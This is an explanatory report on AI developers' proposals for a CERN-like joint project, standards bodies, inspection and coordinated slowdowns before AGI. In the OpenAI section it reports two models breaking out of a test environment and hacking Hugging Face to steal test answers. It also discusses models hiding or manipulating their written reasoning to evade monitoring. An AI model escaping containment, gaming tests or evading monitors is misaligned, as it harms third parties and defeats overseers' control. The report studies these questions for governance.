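# AI developers' calls for a CERN-like collaboration on the final steps to AGI

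## What is being proposed, and what do the terms mean?

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that he would like the world's best minds to take the "final steps" to artificial general intelligence together, in an international project like the physics laboratory CERN. The transcript comes from Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, a newsletter piece of the same week. In August 2026 Hassabis handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind and became its chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, as he and Pichai told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

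His wish is part of a wider debate about how companies and governments should handle the last stretch of development before machines can think as well as people. Several companies are racing to reach that point, and some of their leaders say they would prefer a slower or more cooperative approach. They use similar terms for quite different proposals, so the terms need careful explanation.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis uses the term to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, prefers the phrase "powerful AI". Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, has called AGI under-defined and would like people to agree that the industry has already passed it. Hassabis flatly rejected that view in an interview published by CMSWire.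 If Altman is right, a collaboration meant to start shortly before AGI would already be late.

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Hassabis's essay would make this loose description a formal status, defining a "Frontier Lab" as any organisation whose models pass set thresholds on a regularly updated group of tests. The final stage means the last steps of research and training before AGI exists, which the CERN-like proposals would move out of the companies. Using the term assumes that somebody can recognise these steps while they are happening.

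### CERN and what the speakers borrow from it

CERN is a particle physics laboratory in Geneva that governments jointly fund, govern and use. Twelve European states signed its founding treaty in 1953, and 25 states belong to it today, according to CERN's *Our Member States*. Each state has one vote on the governing Council and sends two delegates, one representing its government and one its scientists. Most decisions need only a simple majority, but in practice the Council aims for near-unanimity, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires the laboratory to do fundamental research, avoid military work and make its results generally available. Over 600 institutes and universities use its machines, the best known of which is the Large Hadron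 Collider.

People who want a CERN for AI mostly borrow CERN's pooled talent, scientific method and international membership. Hassabis included all three in his Davos remark, along with a role for philosophers, social scientists and economists. He did not mention CERN's voting rule, scale of contributions or duty to publish. A treaty obligation to publish everything would be awkward to copy, because an AGI project would probably want to keep its most important result, the trained model, secret.

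The comparison with CERN is weak in other ways too. Chatham House, a London policy institute, traces CERN's origin to research on a scale that no single country could afford. Several AI companies already pay for their own machines, so cost is a weaker argument for a shared AI laboratory, and its supporters would have to justify it on grounds of safety or fairness. Chatham House also notes that most leading AI laboratories are in the United States and China. Neither country is a member of CERN. The United States has observer status for the Large Hadron Collider, and China has a cooperation agreement.

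### Five arrangements that share a vocabulary

The proposals are easy to confuse, as the Davos exchange shows. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in the development of bigger models if all the other big companies were willing. He answered "I think so", then described a joint laboratory. A company could accept a pause without a joint laboratory, or the reverse. At least three other arrangements come up in the same conversations.

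| Arrangement | Who builds the most capable models | Who checks | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project that builds AGI | The project, with pooled staff and computers | The project's own safety staff and any outside overseers its members appoint | The member countries or companies, under a voting rule they would have to negotiate |
| Joint project for safety research only | The companies, as now | The project's researchers, on models the companies let them examine | The project's members choose the research; the companies still choose what to build and release |
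| Inspection agency | Companies or states | The agency's inspectors | States, by treaty and national law |
| Standards body | The companies | The body's testers, before release | The body sets the tests; a government can make passing them compulsory |
| Coordinated slowdown | Each company, at an agreed pace | The parties themselves, or an inspector they all accept | The parties to the agreement |

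The joint project that builds AGI is the most ambitious of the five, and the closest to what Hassabis described. The policy researcher Miles Brundage defines it most fully in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. Many countries and companies would pool their resources in one civilian development effort, possibly spread over several sites, which would over time become the leading developer of advanced AI. In his plan, members would first build very secure chips and data centres, then agree on a safety plan, and only then push AI well beyond human intelligence and distribute the benefits. He favours this order because pooled discoveries are worth stealing, and a project that raised capabilities before securing them might end up arming a reckless competitor.

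One of his reasons for wanting such a project is that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher now each help only one team, which may not be the team with the most capable model. Another is that a project far ahead of everybody else could pause to work on a safety problem, which companies in a close race can't do. This second reason holds only if developers outside the project stop or fall well behind, because otherwise the joint project would be just another competitor.

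Brundage acknowledges that his definition leaves most of the design open, including which countries would join, whether the project would start from scratch or grow out of existing companies, and whether it would replace those companies' work or run alongside it. Specialists were discussing the idea before the recent speeches. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which Brundage co-wrote, lists a "joint AI megaproject" among the ways policymakers could steer computing power toward beneficial uses.

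A joint project for safety research asks much less of the companies. They would go on building, and a publicly funded institute would study how to make their models safe. Chatham House says the institute would need its own data centres, steady funding, and privileged access to the companies' models and training data. Access is the weak point because the institute would probably not control the most capable systems, so it would depend on what commercial developers chose to show it and would learn of problems late. Being outside the companies might also hurt, if it drew safety researchers away from where they can watch the work up close. Hassabis has used the CERN comparison for this version too, in an older remark about coordinating safety research that is quoted in *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong. The comparison alone therefore isn't enough to identify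 which project a speaker means.

An inspection agency would monitor AI development without building AI itself. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which issues nuclear safety standards and supports inspections, while countries enforce the standards through their own laws. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues for such an agency, on the premise that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than it lacks research. Inspectors need something they can find and count, which for AI is most likely chips. Sastry and colleagues point out that training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that use a lot of power, and that a handful of suppliers dominate key steps in making the chips. Algorithms and trained models are much harder to track because anyone who has them can copy them.

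A standards body also leaves companies to build the models, but it tests finished models against set requirements. It need not be international, and Hassabis's July essay proposes an American one, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that polices securities brokers under federal oversight. At first, developers would voluntarily submit models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattack and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. Industry would provide most of the funding.

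This proposal has had the most visible support of the five. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all wanted outside testing of frontier models before release, with the United States setting the terms. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, described support for Hassabis's version as growing. The proposal also differs greatly from CERN, which the July essay doesn't mention. A body that examines a model in the month before its release has little control over the research that produced it, and that research makes up the final stage.

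Under a coordinated slowdown, each company would keep its own staff, models and secrets, but all would agree to slow down or pause. At Davos, Hassabis and Amodei both said they would prefer a slower pace but could not manage it alone. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party would be better off if all held back, yet each does better by pressing on whatever the others do. Amodei said the difficulty was enforcement, because it is very hard to get an agreement in which both sides really slow down. If he is right, a slowdown needs some form of inspection to work.

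Some proposals combine several of these. Hassabis's standards body, for example, could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier developers if things became serious enough. A related but stronger proposal is for states to bind themselves by treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that governments halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, while keeping today's safe applications available.

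### The European use of the name

In Brussels, "CERN for AI" usually means something different. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for one, and Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* treats her call as a possible catalyst for Europe's technology sector. The same think tank's *CERN for AI* proposes a public effort, costing €35 billion over three years, to build trustworthy European models so that Europe need not rely on foreign firms. In February 2025, von der Leyen announced €20 billion of EU money for an AI investment partnership. Research Professional News' *Cern for AI seen as a positive step* (2025) applied the same label to it, though she had given few details of how the money would be used.

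Shared computing and a public laboratory may be good ideas for Europe, but they would add a competitor or strengthen existing ones, whereas Hassabis wants competition to give way to collaboration in the final steps to AGI. Counts of support for a "CERN for AI" should therefore separate the two ideas. The label may be broader still. One commenter, who disclosed drafting the reply with the AI model Claude, wrote under *A CERN for AI is a distraction* that the Simon Institute had found 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects under the name, with aims ranging from testing models to securing European computing power.

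### The race in late 2026

Hassabis wrote in July that the field was locked in an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". By early December the strongest publicly available models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the summer, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) had described Google as struggling to keep pace with the other two, but Google has since released its Gemini 4 models. Chinese developers are some months behind, but close enough to cause alarm. When the Chinese company Moonshot presented its model Kimi K3 in July, Kahn wrote that it had shocked the world. If the American companies alone paused for longer than this gap of some months, they would probably lose the lead.

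The newsletter Nonzero reported that people inside the big laboratories were saying in January that AI coding tools had begun to speed up AI progress. It did not yet consider this recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems produce their own more capable successors with few or no people involved. Since then, AI has done a growing share of AI research, and it now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. CERN brings physicists together around a machine, but in a joint project on the final steps to AGI, AI might do much of the research itself. Members might then mainly pool computing power and the authority to stop the work.

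None of the companies has slowed down in the meantime. In August, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave Hassabis more time to shape the future of AGI, and told staff in the same message that the company had "to accelerate all this work". The remaining questions are what the developers' leaders have proposed for a joint final stage, how specific they have been, and whether anything they have said binds their companies to act.

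## What have Google DeepMind's leaders said?

Demis Hassabis has talked since at least March 2022 about gathering the world's best scientists shortly before AGI arrives. At first he wanted them to examine AI systems during a pause, then to research safety, and from 2024 to work together on the final steps to AGI. By spring 2026 he was mostly describing the idea as what should have happened. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and is now its chief AGI scientist, has said far less about it.

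### The plan before ChatGPT

Hassabis gave the fullest account of his original plan in an April 2026 interview with Cleo Abram. The full transcript is online as Huge Conversations' *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*. He said that when he started out in AI, 20 or 30 years earlier, his ideal was for the best scientists to work toward AGI in "a kind of CERN-like effort", taking their time and making sure they understood each step. Meanwhile, everybody else would benefit from narrower programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He thought this careful approach might take a decade or two longer.

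Without the narrow programs, such a delay would be very hard to defend to anyone with a disease that AGI might cure. AlphaFold is decent evidence that these programs can help. Hassabis told Abram that over three million scientists use it, but he also said that knowing a protein's structure is only a small part of discovering a drug, and that the drugs AlphaFold has helped with had only reached clinical trials. So the slow route would probably have meant later cures for some diseases, which he seems to accept.

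Recollections of decades-old plans deserve some caution, particularly from someone whose company then had to catch up with a rival, but there is an earlier record. In *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis*, a March 2022 episode of DeepMind's own podcast, the presenter Hannah Fry asked Hassabis whether DeepMind had a responsibility to "hit pause at any point". "Potentially", he answered, according to excerpts in *DeepMind* (2022), a LessWrong post. He said he had always imagined that in the "gray zone" close to AGI it might be best to stop pushing the systems' performance, so that researchers could analyse them in minute detail and maybe prove mathematically where their limits lay. He wanted the world's greatest minds to work on the problem, and had already told the mathematician Terence Tao that it was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis. He called this gathering "Avengers assembled",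 after the comic-book superheroes.

In those excerpts, the scientists' job is to understand systems that already exist. Neither CERN nor a shared laboratory that builds anything comes up. The episode came out about eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Hassabis can't have thought of the idea as a response to being overtaken. He was also urging caution more generally. A few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, he told TIME that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", as Perrigo recalled in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (2025).

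He didn't say who would have to pause. One reader of the podcast excerpts asked whether he meant a worldwide halt or only one at DeepMind, and why, if there was so much important work to do, he wouldn't start it earlier. Fry had asked about DeepMind's own responsibility, and "potentially" is a natural answer from someone who can imagine his company stopping alone. Four years later he said that stopping alone would be no use.

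### Borrowing the name of CERN

In October 2023, Hassabis told the Guardian that he would love to see an equivalent of CERN for AI safety that would oversee research globally, according to International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*. In the same interview, he complained that the international community had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change, and said the world must not repeat that delay with AI.

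At the TED conference in 2024, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked Hassabis what would stop a company that had spent $100 billion and was falling behind from trying to catch up by letting an AI rewrite its own code over a weekend. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Hassabis replied that "as we get closer to AGI, we need to collaborate more". He also said that the technology was still fairly new, that the scientists in rival laboratories knew each other well, and that what was happening at the moment was "probably" OK.

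He also gave Anderson a technical reason for collaborating on the final steps to AGI. He suspected there are many ways to build AGI, some safe and understandable and others risky. In his view, humanity therefore has to get through a "bottleneck" in which the first AGI systems have safe architectures, ideally with mathematical guarantees about what they do. Many different systems could then branch off from those.

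If he is right about this, the collaboration only needs to last a limited time. But it would also need a say in how people build the first AGI, because good safety research doesn't help much if the company that gets there first ignores it and picks a risky architecture. This may be why his CERN comparison soon moved from safety research to AGI itself, though he hasn't given this as the reason.

The new version appears in a second podcast conversation with Fry, which Metacast's *Unreasonably Effective AI with Demis Hassabis* (2024) dates to 14 August 2024. A listener's notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, paraphrase Hassabis as saying he still believed that a "CERN for AI" would be the safest way to handle the last few years of work before AGI. The notes list this under "Avengers assembled", so the Avengers and CERN comparisons had by then merged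 into one idea. He also wanted countries to cooperate on building AGI with safe architectures, after which everyone could have their own.

In the same conversation, he said that publishing scientific research is almost always good, but not for technologies that people can use for harm as easily as for good, and he counted AGI among these. He expected openness to become dangerous in two to four years, or once AI systems acted more independently. His version of CERN would therefore apparently not have CERN's duty to publish.

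### Doubts about geopolitics

In 2025 Hassabis called for international cooperation several times, nearly always adding that he wasn't sure it could happen. He was at the AI Action Summit in Paris that February when the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement on AI safety. "Just look at climate," he said in an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*. "There seems to be less cooperation." He had used climate change in 2023 to warn against delay, but was now using it as evidence that countries might not cooperate at all.

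He told Axios that the effort "has to be international", since otherwise nations would compete, and that it would need governments, companies, academics and civil society. He had no specific plan for bringing them together.

By April, Ibon (2025) had reported in *AGI by 2035?* that Hassabis was calling for a more structured version, with an international AGI research hub in the style of CERN and an oversight body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Pairing them makes sense, because a joint laboratory can't by itself stop somebody from building AGI elsewhere, but inspectors might. The plan would still leave open who decides how countries use the result. That seems like a job for something closer to the United Nations, but Ibon mentions no such body. She also doesn't quote Hassabis's description of the plan or name the occasion, so her article is weak evidence for exactly what he proposed.

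Hassabis's own words from the same month are less ambitious. When Perrigo asked what kept him up at night, he named "this question of international standards and cooperation", between companies and researchers as well as countries, "as we get towards the final steps of AGI". He later used the phrase "final steps" again at Davos, but here he spoke of standards for how people build and deploy AI and did not propose a shared laboratory.

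Perrigo also pressed Hassabis about military work. Google had promised in 2014 not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, but by 2025 it was selling that technology to armed forces, including those of the United States and Israel. Hassabis denied that he had compromised. He said the world had become much more dangerous and nobody could still take for granted that democratic values would win out. He thought DeepMind had something like a moral duty to help with cyber defence and biosecurity, and that this was very important for the West.

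That is hard to reconcile with a laboratory for the whole world. CERN's convention rules out military work, and someone who worries about whether democracies will prevail has a good reason not to share AGI research with every country that wants to join. Hassabis may have had an answer, perhaps a limit on membership, but he didn't give one to Perrigo.

In June 2025, at the South by Southwest festival in London, Demis Hassabis said that AI crosses all borders, and that many countries are researching it or hosting the data centres. He said anything meaningful therefore needed "some sort of international cooperation or collaboration", but that this was "looking quite difficult in today's geopolitical context". He recommended "smart, adaptable regulation". The quotations come from AFP's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation 'difficult'* (2025).

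### Davos, January 2026

Hassabis made his best-known statement on the subject when Emily Chang asked him about a hypothetical pause that all the other big AI companies would join, to give regulation and society time to catch up. He told her he had always dreamed that people would collaborate scientifically as AGI came close.

Hassabis then said, in an extract quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), that a pause by a single company, a single nation or even the whole West would not be useful, because "it's no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards. He called international cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment" and said this would have to change before anyone could take the final steps in the rigorous way he wanted.

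Robert Wright, whose Nonzero newsletter is the source of the extract, noted that AI safety advocates applauded Hassabis online for saying this. Wright was less impressed, arguing that it is pretty easy to say when nobody expects all the other players to agree any time soon.

Wright has a point, although Chang's question already assumed that the other companies would agree, so Hassabis could hardly have left that condition out of his answer. The condition he added himself is more revealing, because in 2022 he could picture DeepMind pausing as it neared AGI, and by 2026 he saw no use in a pause unless the whole world joined it. His mention of "minimum standards" softens this a little, since countries could agree on some safety rules for new models long before they agreed to share a laboratory. His answer doesn't make clear which of the two he would need before slowing down.

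The same week, Hassabis spoke alongside Anthropic's Dario Amodei in a session called "The Day After AGI", moderated by Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said he wished for a slower pace and added that it "would require some coordination".

Minton Beddoes then told Amodei that a CERN-like organisation was "a million years from where we are". Neither man had mentioned CERN on that stage, so she was presumably thinking of remarks made elsewhere. Nobody defended the idea. Amodei moved on to chip sales to China, and Hassabis next spoke in reply to a different question.

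He was sure that researchers would solve the technical side of AI risk if they had enough time and focus, and "all the best minds collaborating". He thought it would be much harder to make the systems safe if the work stayed split among projects racing each other. His argument for collaboration is optimistic, because he thinks the problem is very tractable and that racing might prevent people from solving it. Someone who expected even the best scientists to fail at making AI safe would want more than a CERN.

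At the end of the session, Minton Beddoes suggested that everybody should hope AGI takes a bit longer. Hassabis said he would prefer that, and that it would be better for the world. She replied, "Well, you guys could do something about that."

### How ChatGPT changed the plan

Three months later Abram reminded Hassabis that he had told the Guardian AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer if he'd had his way. She asked what the world had gained and lost when this didn't happen. He described the plan for a slow, CERN-like effort, then explained why events had gone differently.

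Hassabis said language turned out to be easier than he and his colleagues had expected. They had thought machines would need perhaps one to three more breakthroughs to handle words, concepts and abstractions, but the transformer, a neural network design from researchers at Google, was enough when combined with some reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results. DeepMind and the other leading laboratories were already experimenting with such systems. But the people who build a technology are very aware of its flaws, he said, and they didn't realise how useful the public would find a chatbot that sometimes made things up. OpenAI scaled its system up and released it. Hassabis believes OpenAI itself saw ChatGPT as a kind of research experiment and was surprised when it went viral.

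In the Huge Conversations interview, he said the result was a "ferocious commercial pressure race", along with the rivalry between the United States and China. He had given much the same account at TED two years earlier, but in a more positive tone. He said then that the public's enthusiasm had shown the science was ready for general use, and called this "pretty exciting in many ways".

Hassabis's account leaves out Google's part in the race. ChatGPT may have started it, but Google declared an emergency and put Hassabis in charge of all its AI work, including the consumer products. *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that his response to ChatGPT was "This is war". Google may have had no good alternative, but it chose to compete, and that helped create the race.

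Hassabis also told Abram that there are some gains. Progress is faster, and people can use systems that are only three to six months behind those in the laboratories. Society can adjust in small steps, which he thinks is better than having AGI arrive as a shock. Millions of users also find faults that no amount of in-house testing would. These gains all count against a CERN-like project, or at least a secretive one, which would lose most of them. He didn't say how scientists working in secret would find the faults that the public now finds.

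He described himself as a scientist first but also "a pragmatic engineer" who has to deal with the world as he finds it. For now, he asked only for cooperation on safety among the leading laboratories, academics and the AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models.

Also in April 2026, Hassabis appeared at an event in London with Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote *The Infinity Machine*, a new biography of him. Ahmed reported that Hassabis described a "gnawing feeling" that "getting AGI safely over the line for humanity" was much more important than the commercial race. He said DeepMind was now "only one actor", alongside five or six other leaders and the Chinese laboratories. He said he would "ideally" like more international coordination on safety, but that geopolitics made it very hard. Ahmed's account does not mention a joint laboratory.

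Mallaby was asked whether the world could trust Hassabis with such a task. After interviewing him for more than 30 hours and speaking with about 100 people around him, Mallaby was confident that Hassabis had good values. But good values don't help much with the problem Hassabis had just described, that a well-meaning company can't slow the others down.

### What changed and what didn't

| When and where | What the scientists would do together | How he put it |
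|---|---|---|
| March 2022, DeepMind podcast | Examine AI systems during a pause near AGI | Might be the best thing to do |
| October 2023, The Guardian | Research AI safety | Would love to see it |
| August 2024, DeepMind podcast | Work through the final few years before AGI | Still the best path |
| April 2025, as Ibon reported it | Research AGI, with a separate inspection agency | A call to set it up |
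| January 2026, Bloomberg at Davos | Take the final steps to AGI | A lifelong dream that needs the whole world to agree |
| April 2026, Huge Conversations | Work toward AGI, understanding each step | How it would have gone in an ideal world |

Hassabis almost always mentions rigorous science, the world's best minds and people from outside technology, but the role he gives the last group has grown. In 2022 he wanted philosophers, sociologists and psychologists to help define terms such as "happiness", so that engineers could give AI systems sensible goals. In Paris in 2025 he wanted economists, philosophers and social scientists to think about what the world should be like after AGI. At Davos he included such people in the collaboration itself, where they would help work out what humanity wants from the technology.

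His shift from safety research to building AGI is real, but less clear-cut than it looks in the table. He gave safety as the purpose in 2024 too, and in April 2026 he was again asking the laboratories to cooperate on safety while each builds its own models. He may not distinguish sharply between making AGI safe and building it. Many researchers would agree, but the distinction matters a great deal to a company that has to decide whether to give up its most valuable project.

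The note of regret also partly reflects the questions he was asked. Chang asked what he would advocate, and he told her what he would like to see happen. Three months later, Abram asked what the world had lost, which invites an answer about the past. His answer to Abram therefore doesn't show that he had given up on the idea, though his practical proposals were already moving away from it.

### A new role, and a word from Shane Legg

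By July 2026, Hassabis and Amodei had called for a US-led coalition at a meeting of the G7 group of large democracies, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*. Hassabis's essay that month proposed an American standards body. Only half a year earlier, he had said that agreement within the West would be no use on its own. The two positions are compatible if the American body is a first step toward a wider agreement, and starting with one government is easier than starting with all of them.

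Hassabis then moved from chief executive to chair on 5 August. In messages to staff, he and Pichai both said the move would let him concentrate on AGI, and Pichai said the two had been discussing such a role for a long time.

Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) pointed to other pressures too: Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, and several top researchers, including one of Gemini's leaders, had left for competitors. Both explanations could be true. Hassabis had wanted for years to work on the larger questions, and Google had its own reasons to want somebody else in charge of shipping products.

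Hassabis soon used the extra time. Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to AI's top table* (2026) reported in mid-August that he was pressing for independent oversight of the most powerful models. He now seems freer than other AI leaders to spend months persuading governments to join a joint project.

But he also has less direct power over what Google builds. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over development of the Gemini models and reports to Pichai, while Hassabis advises. If the final stage began tomorrow, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai would probably decide whether to stop a training run or share a model. Hassabis's farewell note didn't mention a joint project. He told staff that it was critical to "collectively get the next steps right". He then said that Google had "all the ingredients to lead from here" and that he firmly believed it would.

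In September Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays and debate about AGI. Its directors are Legg, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the launch essay lists loss of control over future self-improving systems as a concern. The institute warns readers not to take its essays as Google's official view, which limits how far they can be read as promises.

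Legg, who edits the platform, told the Financial Times at the time that AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls. A few days earlier, Amodei had called for AI companies to slow their releases of frontier models without pausing them. Legg called this "interesting directionally" and "worth considering". This appears to be the closest he has publicly come to supporting joint action, though the remark is cautious and the proposal is limited. Companies that release models more slowly can still train new ones at full speed, so the final steps to AGI might come just as soon even if every developer did as Amodei asked.

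## What have other AI developers proposed for the last stage?

Google DeepMind's American rivals have mostly asked for outside oversight, or for some way to slow down together. In 2023, three of OpenAI's founders went further and suggested that governments might bring the leading AI efforts into a single project, which is closer to Hassabis's idea than anything Anthropic has proposed. OpenAI's 2026 plans don't include such a project, and its leaders now talk about a way for developers to slow down together.

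### OpenAI

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever thought the leading developers would need some coordination and gave two examples of how it might work. Major governments could set up "a project that many current efforts become part of". Or developers could agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year, with a new organisation to back the agreement.

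The government-backed project would be the most ambitious kind of joint project, and the yearly limit would be a coordinated slowdown. The founders didn't say which they preferred. They described the project in half a sentence and didn't say who would join or who would own the results, so it's hard to know how seriously they meant it. Still, they published the idea more than a year before the podcast in which Hassabis called a "CERN for AI" the best path for the final years before AGI.

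OpenAI's project might also have started later than the one Hassabis wants. The post is about superintelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI dramatically more capable than even AGI, so companies could have built AGI separately and joined forces afterwards. The later start matters little if superintelligence comes decades after AGI, but if it comes within months, the companies would probably have no time to organise a joint project.

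Another weakness of the yearly limit is that there is no agreed unit for capability. OpenAI had suggested in an earlier post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that the most advanced efforts might at some point limit the growth of the computing power they use to train new models. Computing power is easier to measure because an inspector can count chips. But a developer that finds a better algorithm can make its models more capable without using more chips, so a limit on computing power would miss some of the progress it was meant to slow.

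The founders were more definite about inspection, and thought the world would probably need something like the IAEA for any AI effort above a certain level of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a company deploys a model. Companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could then implement it, before any international agency existed. Developers of less powerful models would be exempt.

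Three years later, OpenAI's plans still included the inspection and the slowdown, but not the joint project. In June 2026, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that OpenAI had long believed an international organisation should eventually coordinate the leading AI efforts. They wrote that one of its goals should be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work can keep up.

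Opponents of a CERN for AGI could use an argument from the same post. Altman and Pachocki don't want a future in which "a small number of institutions control most of the capability". A joint project that became the world's leading developer would be one such institution, though they don't discuss this case. Its supporters could reply that a laboratory run by dozens of countries spreads power more widely than a handful of companies do. That seems true of the number of governments involved, but not of the number of organisations that can build the technology.

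Altman became more outspoken in July, after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a security test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, he said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He also told reporters he had discussed with White House officials "the need to pace it as the models get more capable".

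Pachocki gave the most detailed case for slowing down on 6 September. The idea of racing ahead at all costs, wrote Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". He believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer. (Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what is right by human standards.)

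Pachocki worries that OpenAI's main way of monitoring its models is becoming less reliable as they become more capable. To check how models behave in new situations, the company reads the reasoning they write out before they answer. It avoids rewarding or penalising that reasoning in training, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. But newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down, and they are getting better at manipulating what they do write. He expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing limit on AI progress.

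He wants safety requirements that developers must meet before they continue, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. This would work like a standards body, except that the requirements would apply during development as well as before release. Until they exist, he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common, and he says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. Hassabis told Emily Chang in January that a pause by one company would be no use, so the two disagree about this, at least in public.

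Pachocki also explained why OpenAI is still directing its research towards recursive self-improvement. He believes a company has no other way to stay at the frontier, though he doubts that greatly speeding up this research is right for the field as a whole and would like everybody to slow it down. The New York legislator Alex Bores was more critical of the industry's warnings. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

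### Anthropic

At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei suggested that slowing down might be up to him and Hassabis if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China. The contest would then be between the two of them rather than between two countries, he said, and he was "very confident" that they could work that out, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

Amodei made this remark in passing during a live discussion, so it probably shouldn't carry much weight. Taken literally, it describes a coordinated slowdown between two American companies. He didn't say what the companies would agree to, or what OpenAI would do in the meantime. The slowdown also depends on chip controls holding Chinese developers back for long enough.

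Anthropic made a more careful offer on 4 June in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for the company's in-house institute. Favaro and Clark were worried about recursive self-improvement. One of their examples is an experiment in which Anthropic asked AI agents to find out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the stronger model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000.

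People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models. But the experiment helps explain why Anthropic's proposal differs so much from CERN. Gathering the best human scientists in one place won't do much to control how fast AI systems do research.

Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. They say Anthropic will help build the systems this would require, which would let developers check that others had slowed down and that nobody was using the pause to get ahead in secret. "If such systems existed", they write, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that "other developers at or near the frontier" did the same "in a verifiable manner".

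The pledge applies only if somebody first builds the verification systems, the other developers then act, and Anthropic can confirm that they have. It doesn't define which companies count as near the frontier, so one company's refusal could perhaps release Anthropic from acting. Anthropic could also meet the pledge by slowing down instead of pausing, and the pledge doesn't specify by how much. The phrase "we expect that we would" is a prediction about Anthropic's own behaviour, which is weaker than a promise.

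Favaro and Clark say the conditions would be hard to meet. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same circumstances, and settle in advance what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Developers would be tempted to cheat, because one that carried on could take the lead. Cheating would also be easier than in nuclear arms control, since a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses equipment that has many other purposes. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles, as a sign that verification can work. But they say such arrangements took decades to build, and that there won't be that much time with AI.

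They also considered having Anthropic stop alone. It could do so immediately, but they thought this would mainly change which company was in front. Stopping might still be worth something if the new leader were as careful as Anthropic, or if the example persuaded others, though they give neither possibility much attention.

Axios described Anthropic as the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, which is true only if the yearly limit OpenAI proposed in 2023 doesn't count. In China, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) described the essay as a call for the world's major laboratories to slow or pause their work, and noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing a few days before. The timing is fair to point out, but Favaro and Clark asked for the ability to pause, not for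 anyone to pause in June.

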